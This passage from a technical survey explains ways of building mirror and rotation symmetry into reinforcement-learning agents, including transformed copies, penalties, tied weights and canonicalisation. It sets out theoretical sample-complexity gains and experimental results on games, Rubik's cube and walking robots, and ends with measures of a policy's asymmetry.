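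Once the agent visits both walls, its policy at each wall serves as a label for its policy at the other, and the penalty rewards the two for agreeing even if they agree on the worse move. Augmentation avoids this problem because each copy includes evidence of how well the move turned out. The paper gives this as a reason augmentation learned faster than the penalty in its experiments.

Zhen and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for the weight w with PPO on simulated walkers. A weight of 0.1 worked best, and training became unstable at 0.25 and above. Lowering w steadily to zero during training worked better than keeping it fixed. They also penalised differences between V(s) and V(gs), and removing this penalty hurt performance more than removing the one on the policy. A value of w that works in one program may not work in another, since some programs square the difference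 and others don't, and some sum it over an episode while others average it.

Transformed copies and penalties can also correct for one-sided data. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. If that experience is one-sided, the policy can be too. Training on transformed copies worked better than training without them. Penalizing the difference between the last hidden layer's outputs for an observation and its copy worked about as well or better. Like the penalty of Raileanu and colleagues, this one suits only transformations that leave the action unchanged.

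### Building the symmetry into the weights

Copies and penalties push the agent towards symmetry, whereas weight tying makes an asymmetric policy impossible. The earlier agent with ten free weights out of sixteen used weight tying, as did Charniak's rotating kernel. Van der Pol and colleagues found a way to work out which weights to tie without solving each case by hand.

Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input z by a matrix W. Let L be the matrix that transforms the input and K the one that transforms the output. The layer is then equivariant if

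K W z = W L z for every input z

This holds for every z only if K W = W L.

For the walls, we can keep just the flags "wall left" and "wall right" and the moves left and right. W then has one row for each move and one column for each flag. Let (p, q) be the row of weights for "left" and (u, v) the row for "right". K swaps the moves, so K W has rows (u, v) and (p, q). L swaps the flags, so W L has rows (q, p) and (v, u). K W and W L are equal only if u = q and v = p. This reduces the four weights to two, one for stepping into the wall and one for stepping away from it.

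Solving by hand gets laborious for larger groups. The symmetriser does the job by averaging:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, including the one that does nothing. The result always satisfies the constraint, because transforming it by any member of the group only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A matrix that already satisfies the constraint comes out unchanged.

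Now feed the symmetriser the update from the first bump. The mirror swaps both the rows and the columns.

| Weight | Update from the bump | Its mirror image | Average of the two | Update with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "wall left" to "left" | 0 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| From "wall right" to "left" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| From "wall left" to "right" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
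| From "wall right" to "right" | −0.75 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 |

The averaged update has the right pattern but is half the size of the shared one. The bump produced a single change of −0.75, and averaging splits it between two entries of the matrix. With shared weights, the two entries are one number used in two places. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients from both places, here 0 and −0.75, so both entries change by the full −0.75. If up and down follow the same pattern, the probability of bumping falls from 0.25 to 0.168 at both walls with the averaged update and to 0.109 with the shared one.

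This matters because the network of van der Pol and colleagues learns coefficients for a set of basis matrices instead of storing p and q directly. They draw many random matrices, symmetrise each one, and use a standard decomposition to extract the basis, a small set of matrices from which every symmetric W can be built. The network learns one coefficient for each. The decomposition scales each basis matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. For the walls, one basis matrix could have 0.707 in the two "into the wall" entries and 0 elsewhere. The bump would change its coefficient by −0.75 × 0.707 = −0.53, and each of the two weights by −0.53 × 0.707 = −0.375, so a plain gradient step gives the halved update. This acts like a smaller learning rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning the rate separately for each network, which they did.

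A deep network is equivariant if every layer is equivariant and adjacent layers use the same rule for how the numbers passed between them transform. In the hidden layers, van der Pol and colleagues keep one copy of each feature for every transformation in the group, and the mirror swaps the copies. Applying the same function to every number, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), doesn't disturb this swap. If the mirror instead reversed a feature's sign, ReLU would break the symmetry, because it turns −2 into 0 but leaves 2 unchanged. For the value estimate, they use a last layer whose output doesn't change under the mirror.

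### CartPole, a grid, Pong and Breakout

In 2020 van der Pol and colleagues tested these networks on three tasks. The first was CartPole, which has a left-right mirror symmetry. The second was a 7-by-7 grid whose edges wrap around. The agent, always at the centre of the picture, chases a prey that usually stands still, and the network respects the four rotations. The third was Pong, where flipping the screen upside down swaps the up and down moves. They trained with PPO on CartPole and with A2C, the on-policy method from Ye and colleagues' arcade experiments, on the other two.

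To check whether any network built from basis matrices learns faster, whatever the basis, they also built networks from random matrices and from the matrices that the symmetriser removes, which are as asymmetric as possible. They used fewer features in the basis networks to keep the number of trainable weights comparable, tuned the learning rate of every network, and ran each setting 15 to 25 times.

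The equivariant network learned fastest on all three tasks. The paper reports this as learning curves, so the gain is hard to state as a single number. On CartPole and Pong, the network with a deliberately asymmetric basis also learned faster than the one with a random basis, a result the paper leaves unexplained.

Van der Pol and colleagues also tested two baselines on Pong that use mirrored data. One randomly mirrored each state and action before training on them. The other fed the network both the screen and its mirror image, mirrored the second output back, and averaged the two policies. Both learned more slowly than the equivariant network. The researchers attribute this to parameter sharing, which augmentation doesn't provide directly. That is probably part of the reason, but the first baseline also trained an on-policy method on mirrored actions without correcting for how often the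 policy would have chosen them.

The second baseline averages a policy with its turned-back mirror image. The resulting policy is exactly equivariant, yet it still learned more slowly. This suggests that the gain comes from how symmetry is built into the layers as well as from the symmetric output.

Their Pong network was not guaranteed to be symmetric overall, because only its convolutional layers were equivariant and ordinary layers followed them. They tried the same arrangement on Breakout, after removing two small decorative blocks that made the screen asymmetric. The equivariant version again did better, but by much less. They tentatively suggest that the ordinary layers on top can undo some of the benefit, and that this matters more in a more complex game.

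### Teaching simulated bodies to walk evenly

Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, had already compared several methods on walking. They trained simulated bodies with PPO, which usually produces a lopsided gait. One method added mirrored copies to the batch, using the ordinary ratio. Another added a penalty with w = 4. A third, phase mirroring, divides each walking cycle in two, learns a policy for the first half and uses its mirror image for the second.

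The fourth method was a symmetric network built from any ordinary network f. For the two walls, it would compute the score of "left" as f(s, gs) and the score of "right" as f(gs, s), where gs is the mirror image of the scene s. Mirroring the scene swaps s and gs, and so swaps the two scores. Moves that mirroring doesn't change, such as "up", would have the score h(s) + h(gs), where h is a second function.

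The researchers expected that a symmetry might double the speed of learning, but it didn't do so consistently. The agent without any symmetry method learned well on a flat two-legged figure and a three-dimensional walker, and on the walker it ended with a higher return than all the symmetry methods. But on Stepper, where the same three-dimensional body has to cross a series of blocks, that agent failed in all five runs and often stood still near the start. The symmetry methods improved the quality of the walk. For the table below, the researchers plotted the angle of a joint against its speed over a stride, separately for the left and right legs, and measured how far apart the two curves were. Lower values mean a more symmetric walk.

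| Method | Flat walker | 3D walker | Stepper | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry method | 1.06 | 2.16 | no regular stride | 0.49 |
| Mirrored copies | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Penalty | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Phase mirroring | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Phase mirroring did best on Cassie, a model of a two-legged robot that learned by imitating a recorded walk with a fixed rhythm. On tasks with no rhythm to imitate, fixing the length of the cycle slowed learning.

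The symmetric network guarantees a symmetric policy but came last among the symmetry methods on Stepper. A symmetric policy can still produce a lopsided walk. If the body starts with its left foot forward, the policy may keep that foot in front throughout, as long as it would keep the right foot in front after the opposite start. A second measure, based on the effort in each leg, ranked the methods differently, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

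In 2019, Abdolhosseini and colleagues found that mirrored copies were the least effective at producing symmetric motion and the penalty was the most consistent. Five years later, *Symmetry Considerations* found that mirrored copies worked better than the penalty. The two studies used different tasks, but they also used different denominators in the probability ratio, and an uncorrected denominator may have made the copies less effective in the 2019 study. Su and colleagues compared mirrored copies with symmetric networks and found that the better choice on real robots varied by task.

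The 2019 study also identified an easily missed mistake that can stop a symmetric network from treating left and right alike. Programs usually rescale each input using its average and spread in past experience. Suppose the agent has spent most of its time at the right-hand wall, so "wall right" averages 0.8 and "wall left" averages 0.1. Subtracting these averages turns a wall on the right into 0.2 and a wall on the left into 0.9, so the two inputs are no longer mirror images. Computing the averages and spreads from the experience pooled with its mirrored copies solves this.

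### Turning every scene to one standard pose

Phase mirroring is a form of canonicalisation in which a clock determines the pose, but more often the scene itself does. In Charniak's room, the designer could mirror the picture whenever the agent is in the right half. The scene with the agent at (2, 5) and the goal at (4, 4) then reaches the policy as (2, 1) and (4, 2). The policy chooses "left", the program turns this back into "right", and the agent bumps into the right-hand wall. The policy learns from this about stepping left at (2, 1), and it will receive the same input when the agent is really there with the goal at (4, 2).

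If the agent is in the middle column, we can use the goal's side to decide whether to mirror the picture. If both are in that column, mirroring doesn't change the picture. The policy therefore receives 310 distinct scenes instead of 600, and any learning method can train on them without changes to the network.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eq.Bot*, apply this to robots that learn by imitation, using quarter turns of the camera image, and state the condition for it to work exactly. Let c(s) be the transformation that takes the standard pose to the scene s. The program gives the policy c(s)⁻¹s and applies c(s) to the action that comes back. The condition is

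c(hs) = h c(s) for every transformation h in the group

If someone turns the scene by h, the policy receives (h c(s))⁻¹hs, which equals c(s)⁻¹s, the same input as before. It therefore chooses the same action, but the program now turns that action by h c(s) instead of c(s). The final action has turned by h, so the agent is equivariant.

The robot can learn which pose is standard. In one version by Deng and colleagues, an ordinary network compares each of the four turned images with a learned reference, and the program picks the closest match. The network doesn't have to be symmetric, because turning the scene only changes the order of the four images, so the program still picks the same one. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a tie breaks the symmetry condition. Small errors from redrawing a turned image can break it too.

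The main weakness appears when the state varies continuously. In CartPole, the designer might reverse every sign whenever the pole leans left. If the pole leans right by 0.001 and is moving right at speed 1, the policy receives (0.001, 1). If it leans left by 0.001 and is still moving right at speed 1, the program reverses the signs and the policy receives (0.001, −1). This tiny change in angle causes a large change in the input, so the force on the cart can jump. With a noisy sensor, the force could jump back and forth many times a second.

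No rule for choosing one pose for both a scene and its mirror image can avoid jumps when the mirror reverses the signs of two or more numbers. This follows from a general result in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024). With two numbers, suppose a rule leaves the scene (1, 0) as it is, and the scene then moves gradually along a half circle, through (0, 1), to (−1, 0). At every point the rule must choose between the scene and its opposite, which are far apart, so it can't switch without a jump. A rule without jumps therefore leaves (−1, 0) as it is too. But (−1, 0) is the mirror image of (1, 0), so the rule should have given both the same pose.

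One option is to run the policy on every transformed version of the scene, transform the outputs back and average them, as in the second Pong baseline. This never introduces a jump, but it takes two runs for a mirror symmetry and eight for all the symmetries of a square. Dym and colleagues propose averaging over a few poses, with weights that change smoothly with the scene so that no pose enters or leaves the average abruptly.

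A change of pose also affects how the agent appears to move. If the agent steps right from the middle column to column 4, the next picture shows it in column 2, as if it had gone left. This does no harm to an agent that sees the whole state, since the step is still a move in the quotient task. But *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (2019) warns that such transitions no longer come from a physical process and may require changes to the learning algorithm. For example, an agent that estimates speed from several successive pictures needs all of them in the same pose.

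### What each method needs and costs

These methods require the designer to supply the maps for states and actions. In *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues instead learn a map from the task to a smaller one while they train the policy. This saves the designer work but gives the agent more to learn. If a symmetry holds only in some places, the designer can stop enforcing it where it fails, as in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025).

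How much computation weight tying adds depends on whether the layer keeps its width or its number of free weights. An ordinary layer from 128 numbers to 128 numbers has 16,384 weights, ignoring the bias, and does 16,384 multiplications. A mirror-tied layer of the same width does as many multiplications but has only 8,192 free weights. Widening it to 181 restores the number of free weights and doubles the multiplications. For a group of eight symmetries, restoring the free weights multiplies them by eight. The agent does this extra computation every time it acts as well as during training, while copies and penalties add computation only during training.

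| Method | What the designer needs | What it guarantees | Added compute | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry augmentation | A way to transform stored experience | Nothing exact | Up to one additional training sample per transformation; none when acting | On-policy methods need the corrected ratio and a nearly symmetric start |
| Penalty | The same, plus a weight w | Nothing exact | One more pass through the network per transformation in training; none when acting | A large w gets in the way of learning |
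| Weight tying | Equivariant layers throughout, and symmetric input scaling | An exactly symmetric policy in every scene, visited or not | None at equal width; a factor of \|G\| at equal numbers of free weights, in training and acting | One ordinary layer or lopsided input scaling removes the guarantee |
| Canonicalisation | A consistent rule for the standard pose | An exactly symmetric policy wherever the pose is unambiguous | One run of the policy plus the cost of choosing the pose | The action can jump where the pose changes |

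## What respecting a symmetry gains

Each of these methods takes extra computation or design work, so a designer needs to know how much it can gain. For an agent that keeps a table with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, the number of transformations in the group G limits how much the table can shrink. A pair can be merged only with the other members of its orbit, and an orbit has at most |G| members, one for each transformation. Mirroring can therefore at most halve the table, and the eight transformations of a square can at most cut it to an eighth.

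Most tables shrink by a factor a little smaller than |G|, because some transformations leave a pair unchanged. By the orbit-stabiliser theorem, the size of a pair's orbit is |G| divided by the number of transformations that leave the pair unchanged. In Charniak's room, 2,400 pairs form 310 orbits, so the table shrinks by a factor of 7.7. In the 3-by-3 room the factor was 6.

### From table entries to episodes

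If every entry needed the same number of visits, the experience an agent needs would shrink by the same factor as its table. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. Sample complexity here means the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible return by more than ε. They start from a 2015 result by Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill, which guarantees with probability 1 − δ that this number is at most about

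H² · C · |S| · |A| · ln(1/δ) / ε²

ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. H is the length of an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of different states that a single move can lead to. An optimal policy for the quotient task gives one for the original, so Mazouz and colleagues apply the formula to the quotient task, where the counts are smaller. Their Theorem 1 says that the bound falls by the product of three orbit sizes: those of the states, the actions and the successor states, which are the states a move can lead to.

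That product can overstate how much symmetry shrinks the table. In the 3-by-3 room with the goal in the centre, the orbits of a side cell and of a move have four members each. Their product is 16, which is more than the eight transformations in the group, and dividing the 36 state-action pairs by 16 would leave 2.25. But the pairs have four different optimal values (0, 0.81, 0.9 and 1), so a correct table needs at least four entries, and the quotient task has six.

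The product would be correct if the group could merge states and actions separately, but a half turn that matches "right" with "left" also moves the agent to the opposite wall. Once a state is in its standard pose, only transformations that leave the state unchanged can still merge its actions. For a cell in the middle of a side, that is a single mirror reflection, which merges the two moves along the wall.

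The problem does not arise in the paper's corollary for a ring of N cells. Rotating the ring changes the state but not the moves, since "two cells clockwise" means the same everywhere. Each state then has N rotated versions and each action only one, so the bound falls by a factor of N, which is |G|, matching the orbit count.

The factor for successor states is easier to defend, because if a move can lead to several states in the same orbit, the quotient task counts them as one. But C is already 1 in any deterministic task, such as Charniak's grid, and it doesn't appear in the paper's lower bound. In the paper's illustration, C · |S| · |A| falls from 64 to 8, a factor of 2 for each of the three. A mirror alone could reduce it only to 16, because it can at most halve the number of state-action pairs and halve the number of successors.

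Continuous tasks have no entries to count, so Mazouz and colleagues use covering numbers, the number of patches of width α needed to cover a space. Suppose a robot on a ring-shaped floor around a target chooses a direction in which to step. Its position takes two numbers and its direction one, which makes roughly 1/α³ combinations. Rotating the position and direction together about the target leaves the task unchanged, so one number is unnecessary and about 1/α² combinations remain. The group of rotations is infinite, and the saving grows as the patches get smaller. Here too the theorem treats states and actions separately. Taken literally, it would leave only the robot's distance from the target and ignore the direction of the step.

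Cioba and colleagues derive a bound by another route, for agents that estimate Q with a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Their kernel treats symmetric pairs as identical, so the agent chooses from a smaller set of functions. In their experiments, agents using this kernel also needed much less experience.

All these results compare guarantees. Dann and Brunskill's bound applies to the hardest task of a given size, and to an agent that keeps a table of its experience and explores systematically. An agent with a neural network does neither, so it could gain less or more from respecting a symmetry.

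### Rings and cubes

Mazouz and colleagues measured the gain with neural networks. In their ring game, one cell of a circle holds a goal with a reward of 10, and each other cell has a 0.7 probability of holding a mine with a reward of −1. The agent can move one or two cells in either direction. It sees its own position and the contents of every cell. They trained two agents by Q-learning with the same small network. For one agent, the program rotated the ring at the start of each game so that the goal was always in the same cell, a form of canonicalisation. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took to learn the game, over ten runs.

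| Cells, also \|G\| | Ordinary agent | With canonicalisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 789 | 493 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 1,966 | 829 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

On rings of up to 35 cells, the gain is far below |G|, and with five cells there is none. One reason is that an ordinary network already generalises. A ring of 20 cells has about 800 million state-action pairs, counting every arrangement of mines, and canonicalisation reduces them to about 40 million. Both agents learned the game after seeing a tiny fraction of either number, so both must have generalised between pairs that no rotation connects. The number of entries in a table is therefore a poor guide to how much experience the network needs.

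At 40 cells the gain is twice |G|. The table argument leaves out that a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so an agent that learns slowly also collects worse data. Suppose an agent moves at random for 1,000 episodes and then makes only one random move in 20, and that finding the goal on one side of a room takes 800 episodes of random moves. An agent with mirror symmetry needs only those 800 episodes. An agent without it needs another 800 for the other side but has only 200 fully random episodes left. The remaining 600 episodes' worth of random moves take 12,000 episodes to collect at the lower rate. The total is 13,000 episodes, about 16 times as many, although the mirror group has only two members.

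The ring agents followed a schedule like this, with the chance of a random move starting at 1 and shrinking by 0.3% at a time to a floor of 0.05. If it shrank once per episode, it reached the floor after about 1,000 episodes. Between 35 and 40 cells the ordinary agent's figure grew 29-fold, while the other agent's grew 1.6-fold. The 29-fold jump looks more like the result of an agent that had mostly stopped exploring than like part of a steady trend. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and it describes the experiment only for rings of up to 30 cells and a single random seed, so it is hard to know what happened at 40.

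A three-dimensional version of the game, with five cells along each axis and 64 moves, has a group of 125 rotations. After 50,000 episodes, the agent with canonicalisation had an average final reward of 17.0, close to the goal's value of 20. The ordinary agent averaged −67.4 and never learned the game, so we can't calculate a speed-up to compare with 125.

The other test was Rubik's cube. The network learns to estimate how far a position is from the solved one, and a search program uses the estimates to look for a solution. The symmetries are the 24 ways of rotating the whole cube. One version of the agent canonicalises the cube, and another uses the equivariant networks of van der Pol and colleagues, which tie the weights. The table shows the percentage of scrambled cubes each version solved.

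| Cube | Ordinary network | Canonicalisation | Tied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3×3 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| 4×4 | 61.7 | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| 5×5 | 42.7 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

The two symmetric versions did about equally well, and both did much better than the ordinary network on the larger cubes. Mazouz and colleagues say that canonicalisation helps by reducing the number of configurations the network must tell apart, but their description of the puzzle doesn't fit that explanation well. The only moves are quarter turns of the six outer faces, so the pieces along each edge of a 5×5 cube always travel together and the inner pieces of a face only spin in place. The 5×5 puzzle therefore has exactly as many reachable positions as a 3×3 cube. Its input is larger, though, at 900 numbers instead of 324.

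The 24 rotations may not merge any of those positions either. Turning the faces of a 3×3 cube leaves the centre stickers in place, so every scramble has the same arrangement of centre colours. A rotated copy has a different arrangement and never occurs as a scramble. Unless the program also swaps the colours, which the paper doesn't mention, merging the copies would remove only positions that the network would never be given. The improvement is large and appears with two different methods, but a smaller table probably isn't the reason for it.

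### Transformed copies or built-in symmetry

In van der Pol and colleagues' Pong experiment, building the symmetry in worked better than training on mirrored screens, but the experiment trained an on-policy method on moves the policy hadn't chosen. Cleaner comparisons come from studies outside reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make predictions from a fixed set of examples. The studies in this part are all of this kind, so they involve no exploration and can't show the kind of gain that came from exploration on the ring.

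Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how three to ten solid objects fall and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that respects all shifts, rotations and reflections of space. With practically unlimited data, the symmetric network's error was about half the ordinary one's at every amount of computation they tried, across a thousandfold range. By their fitted curve, an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

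That advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted the arithmetic each network requires in theory, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel much of a 13-fold advantage until someone writes faster software for it. The largest amount of training computation they tested was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time needed.

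They then fixed the computing budget and varied the amount of data. With few examples, the symmetric network was far ahead of the ordinary one. But the ordinary network caught up completely when they gave it a newly transformed copy of each example on every pass through the data, provided it made thousands of passes. When there was so much data that the network saw each example only once, copies made no difference and the symmetric network kept its lead. So copies can make up for missing data, but they didn't make the ordinary network as efficient with computation.

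*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tested whether respecting a symmetry group of size |G| reduces the data needed by a factor of |G|. In its artificial task, a network classifies whether a point lies on one of a flower's n evenly spaced petals. Rotating the flower by 1/n of a full turn changes no answer, so the group has n members. The paper compared an ordinary network with one that averages its outputs over all n rotated copies of the point. With 12 petals, the ordinary network needed 6,400 training points to reach 80% accuracy, and the averaging network needed 400.

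The 16-fold saving is more than the 12-fold saving that theory predicts, but Adly doubled the size of the training set each time, so the result could have been 8 or 16 but not 12. In a rerun with new random seeds, the averaging network needed 1,600 points instead of 400. Across all the flowers, the saving grew roughly as n to the power 1.28, while the theory predicts a power of 1. A cautious uncertainty range for the power, allowing for differences between runs, is −0.63 to 1.72. A test with more closely spaced training set sizes gave a power of −0.82, with an even wider range. These results are compatible with the theory, but also with no saving at all.

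A control in the same study gave a firmer result. Adly built a third network that averaged over the same number of copies but turned them by the wrong angle. It did clearly worse than the network with the right symmetry and apparently worse than the ordinary one, though the second gap is uncertain. So the gain doesn't come from averaging itself, and imposing a symmetry that the task lacks may hurt performance.

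Adly also trained an ordinary network on all n turned copies of each point. When it was tested on a single copy of each point, its accuracy stayed below 80% on almost every flower with three or more petals, however much data it had. When it also averaged over turned copies at test time, it matched the symmetric network exactly, because both networks then did the same calculation. Many comparisons between training on copies and built-in symmetry give the two networks different amounts of computation at test time, which can make training on copies look worse than it is. The exact match holds only for networks that average their final outputs, because a network with symmetry in every layer does a different calculation.

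Studies disagree about whether built-in symmetry or randomly rotated training examples work better when there is very little data. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025) trained the same network both ways to predict properties of small molecules from the positions of their atoms. The symmetric version's error fell faster as they added data, but the version trained on rotated examples was sometimes more accurate with the smallest training sets. The symmetric version is usually expected to do better there, because it needs no data to learn the symmetry.

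As expected, building quarter-turn symmetry into an image classifier improved accuracy on all nine datasets in *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026), by up to 28 percentage points, and the gain shrank as the training sets grew. On eight of the nine, training on rotated copies did worse than using no symmetry. This may be because most photographs are upright, so the network was trained on views that the test didn't contain.

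Given results like these, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, advises against a fixed rule to always or never enforce symmetry. It adds that symmetric networks can be harder to train and that a project's scarcest resource is often people's time to develop and debug the network.

The choice matters more when the training data are one-sided, as they are for an agent that has only met the right-hand wall. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained two networks to predict where a pushed block ends up. All 1,500 training pushes were in the same quarter of the compass. The test used one set of new pushes, rotated into each of the four quarters. The figures are prediction errors, so lower is better.

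| Direction of the test pushes | Symmetric network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Same quarter as in training | 0.0105 | 0.0166 |
| Turned by 90° | 0.0105 | 0.0713 |
| Turned by 180° | 0.0105 | 0.269 |
| Turned by 270° | 0.0105 | 0.0738 |

The symmetric network's design ensures that its error is the same on familiar pushes and on pushes in the opposite direction. The ordinary network had more than five times as many weights, but its error on pushes in the opposite direction was 16 times its error on familiar ones. The test covered only pushes in the middle of the table, because a push into a wall doesn't rotate in the same way.

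*EqGINO* (2026) describes a similar test with a network that predicts physical quantities, such as pressure, on three-dimensional shapes. All the training shapes were in one standard position. Ordinary networks failed badly when the test shapes were upside down or on their side. Training those networks on rotated copies narrowed the gap to the symmetric network but did not close it.

Enforcing symmetry can reduce accuracy when the situations an agent will face are as one-sided as its training data. In some aerodynamics data, every shape faces the same way, so direction carries useful information that a symmetric network can't use, and its predictions can be worse for new shapes in the usual position. Enforcing symmetry consistently helps on simulations of blood flow, where the shapes vary much more.

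### Robots

Robot tasks again involve exploration, moving bodies and cameras. Mazouz and colleagues used two simulated robot-arm tasks, stacking three blocks and fitting a nut. They took a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with PPO. The symmetric version described both the scene and the movements relative to the robot's own pose. It learned sooner and ended with a higher return on both tasks, but the paper shows the results only as curves.

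Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built mirror symmetry into the controller of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 27 joints. They trained the controller with PPO in simulation for about four hours to walk at random speeds and in random directions. The mirror swaps the left and right limbs and shifts the robot's internal clock by half a step cycle, because the left leg should do now what the right leg does half a cycle later.

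They compared four controllers with the same settings. The table shows how far each one's speed was from the commanded speed and how far its actions were from equivariant, where zero means exactly equivariant.

| Controller | Speed error (cm/s) | Asymmetry of actions (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.43 ± 9.54 | 0.308 |
| With a symmetry penalty | 13.91 ± 8.53 | 0.082 |
| Symmetric policy, ordinary value network | 11.06 ± 8.63 | 0 |
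| Symmetric policy and value network | 9.85 ± 1.54 | 0 |

The fully symmetric controller's error was 40% below the ordinary one's, and it varied much less. The ordinary controller limped, with average steps of 13 cm for one foot and 25 cm for the other. The controller with the penalty tended to drift to the left. The paper gives two values for the penalty controller's error, one of them 12.19 cm/s, so the symmetric controller's error was either 29% or 19% lower. Zhen and colleagues found that penalties are sensitive to their weight, so a better weight might have brought the penalty controller's error below both values.

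The value network made more difference than one might expect, since the robot uses it only during training, to estimate how well each action turned out. An ordinary value network can rate a stumble to the left as worse than the same stumble to the right, which leads to conflicting updates to the policy's shared weights. With only the policy symmetric, the error was 12% higher and varied as much as the ordinary controller's.

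The 40% lower error can't be compared with the mirror group's limit of 2, because it measures quality after a fixed amount of training, not the training needed to reach a fixed quality. Nie and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real robot, which had to walk 10 metres without leaving a marked lane. They report that the symmetric controller again tracked its commands best and also coped with grass, sand, stones and slopes, but they give no figures for these tests.

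With canonicalisation, the result can depend on how well the program chooses the standard pose. Deng and colleagues tried three networks for choosing it on a task in which an arm stacks blocks. The arm's progress score was 75% with a small ordinary network, 86% with a larger one and 87% with a symmetric one. The larger and symmetric networks were 0.2 points apart on LIBERO, a set of easier tasks on which the arm nearly always succeeds.

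The clearest robot version of the two-walls test comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who trained robot arms by imitation, not reinforcement learning. On a real arm, they demonstrated picking up a plush toy on the right and putting it in a bin on the left. They then tested the arm with everything mirrored, straight away or after five demonstrations of the mirrored task. One policy was trained on mirrored copies of the demonstrations, one had mirror symmetry built into its network, and one had neither. Each percentage comes from 30 attempts.

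| Policy | Original side | Mirrored side, no demonstrations | Mirrored side, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 83.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Mirrored copies | 86.7% | 20.0% | 83.3% |
| Symmetry in the network | 76.7% | 0% | 73.3% |

Five demonstrations on the unseen side brought the arm close to its performance on the original side when training used symmetry, but were almost useless when it didn't. Neither method worked well without any demonstrations there, because the mirrored task doesn't look like a mirror image of the original. The robot's wrist is always on the right of its arm, so in a flipped picture it appears on the wrong side. When Zhuang and colleagues moved the simulated camera back, bringing the elbow and shoulder into view, success on the unseen side of the Square task dropped by about 30 points for the policy trained on mirrored copies. Five demonstrations on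 that side nearly made up for the drop.

The 0% for the network with built-in symmetry is surprising. Zhuang and colleagues attribute a similar failure in simulation to randomness. Their policy builds each movement by removing noise in many small steps, and each step adds some fresh noise that isn't mirrored. But this noise is exactly as likely as its mirror image. The policy may therefore act differently in a single pair of mirrored attempts, but its probabilities and its success rate should still be symmetric. The difference in how the two sides look is a likelier cause, perhaps together with some part of the program that treats left and right differently.

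When the demonstrations already covered both sides, adding mirrored copies helped more if there were few demonstrations. On three longer simulated tasks, the copies raised the success rate of one type of policy by an average of 17.8 points with the fewest demonstrations (50 or 100, depending on the task). With the most (200 or 500), the average gain was 2.2 points, and success fell slightly on two of the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that copies can add contradictions. If a person always turns the gripper clockwise to line it up with an object, the mirrored copies show it turning anticlockwise in nearly the same situation. Seeing a second way to do the task may help a policy trained on few demonstrations, but a policy with plenty of data has to learn both ways when one was enough.

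## Measuring what an ordinary agent has learned by itself

An ordinary network can learn part of a symmetry from experience, even if the designer doesn't build it in. It therefore makes sense to check how much the agent has already learned before adding mirrored copies or tied weights. A designer can compare the agent's choices in a scene and in its mirror image, train it on one side and test it on the other, or compare the network's internal representations of the two scenes. An agent can do well on at least one of these tests and still walk into the left-hand wall.

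### Comparing choices in mirrored scenes

An equivariant policy satisfies π(ga | gs) = π(a | s) in every scene. The simplest test measures how far a policy is from this:

gap = average over s and g of ½ Σₐ | π(ga | gs) − π(a | s) |

The gap is 0 for an equivariant policy and 1 for a policy whose moves in the two scenes never match. Measuring it requires running the network once per transformed scene, with no retraining, as *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026) notes for models that plan a robot's movements.

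After its one bump at the right-hand wall, the agent with four wall flags has a gap of 0.141 between that scene and its mirror image. The gap is 0.254 for the agent with the always-on input and 0 for the agents with mirrored weights tied. Averaged over all 25 open cells, the four-flag agent's gap is only 0.056, because it is zero everywhere except along the two side walls. The average can therefore be small even when an agent has learned nothing about a whole wall, so it is better to report the gap separately for the states that matter.

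The gap doesn't measure skill. An untrained agent that gives every move a 25% probability has a gap of 0, and so does an agent that bumps into all four walls equally often. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) proves more generally that adding any equivariant function to a model leaves its score on a similar measure unchanged, so that measure can't detect symmetric mistakes.

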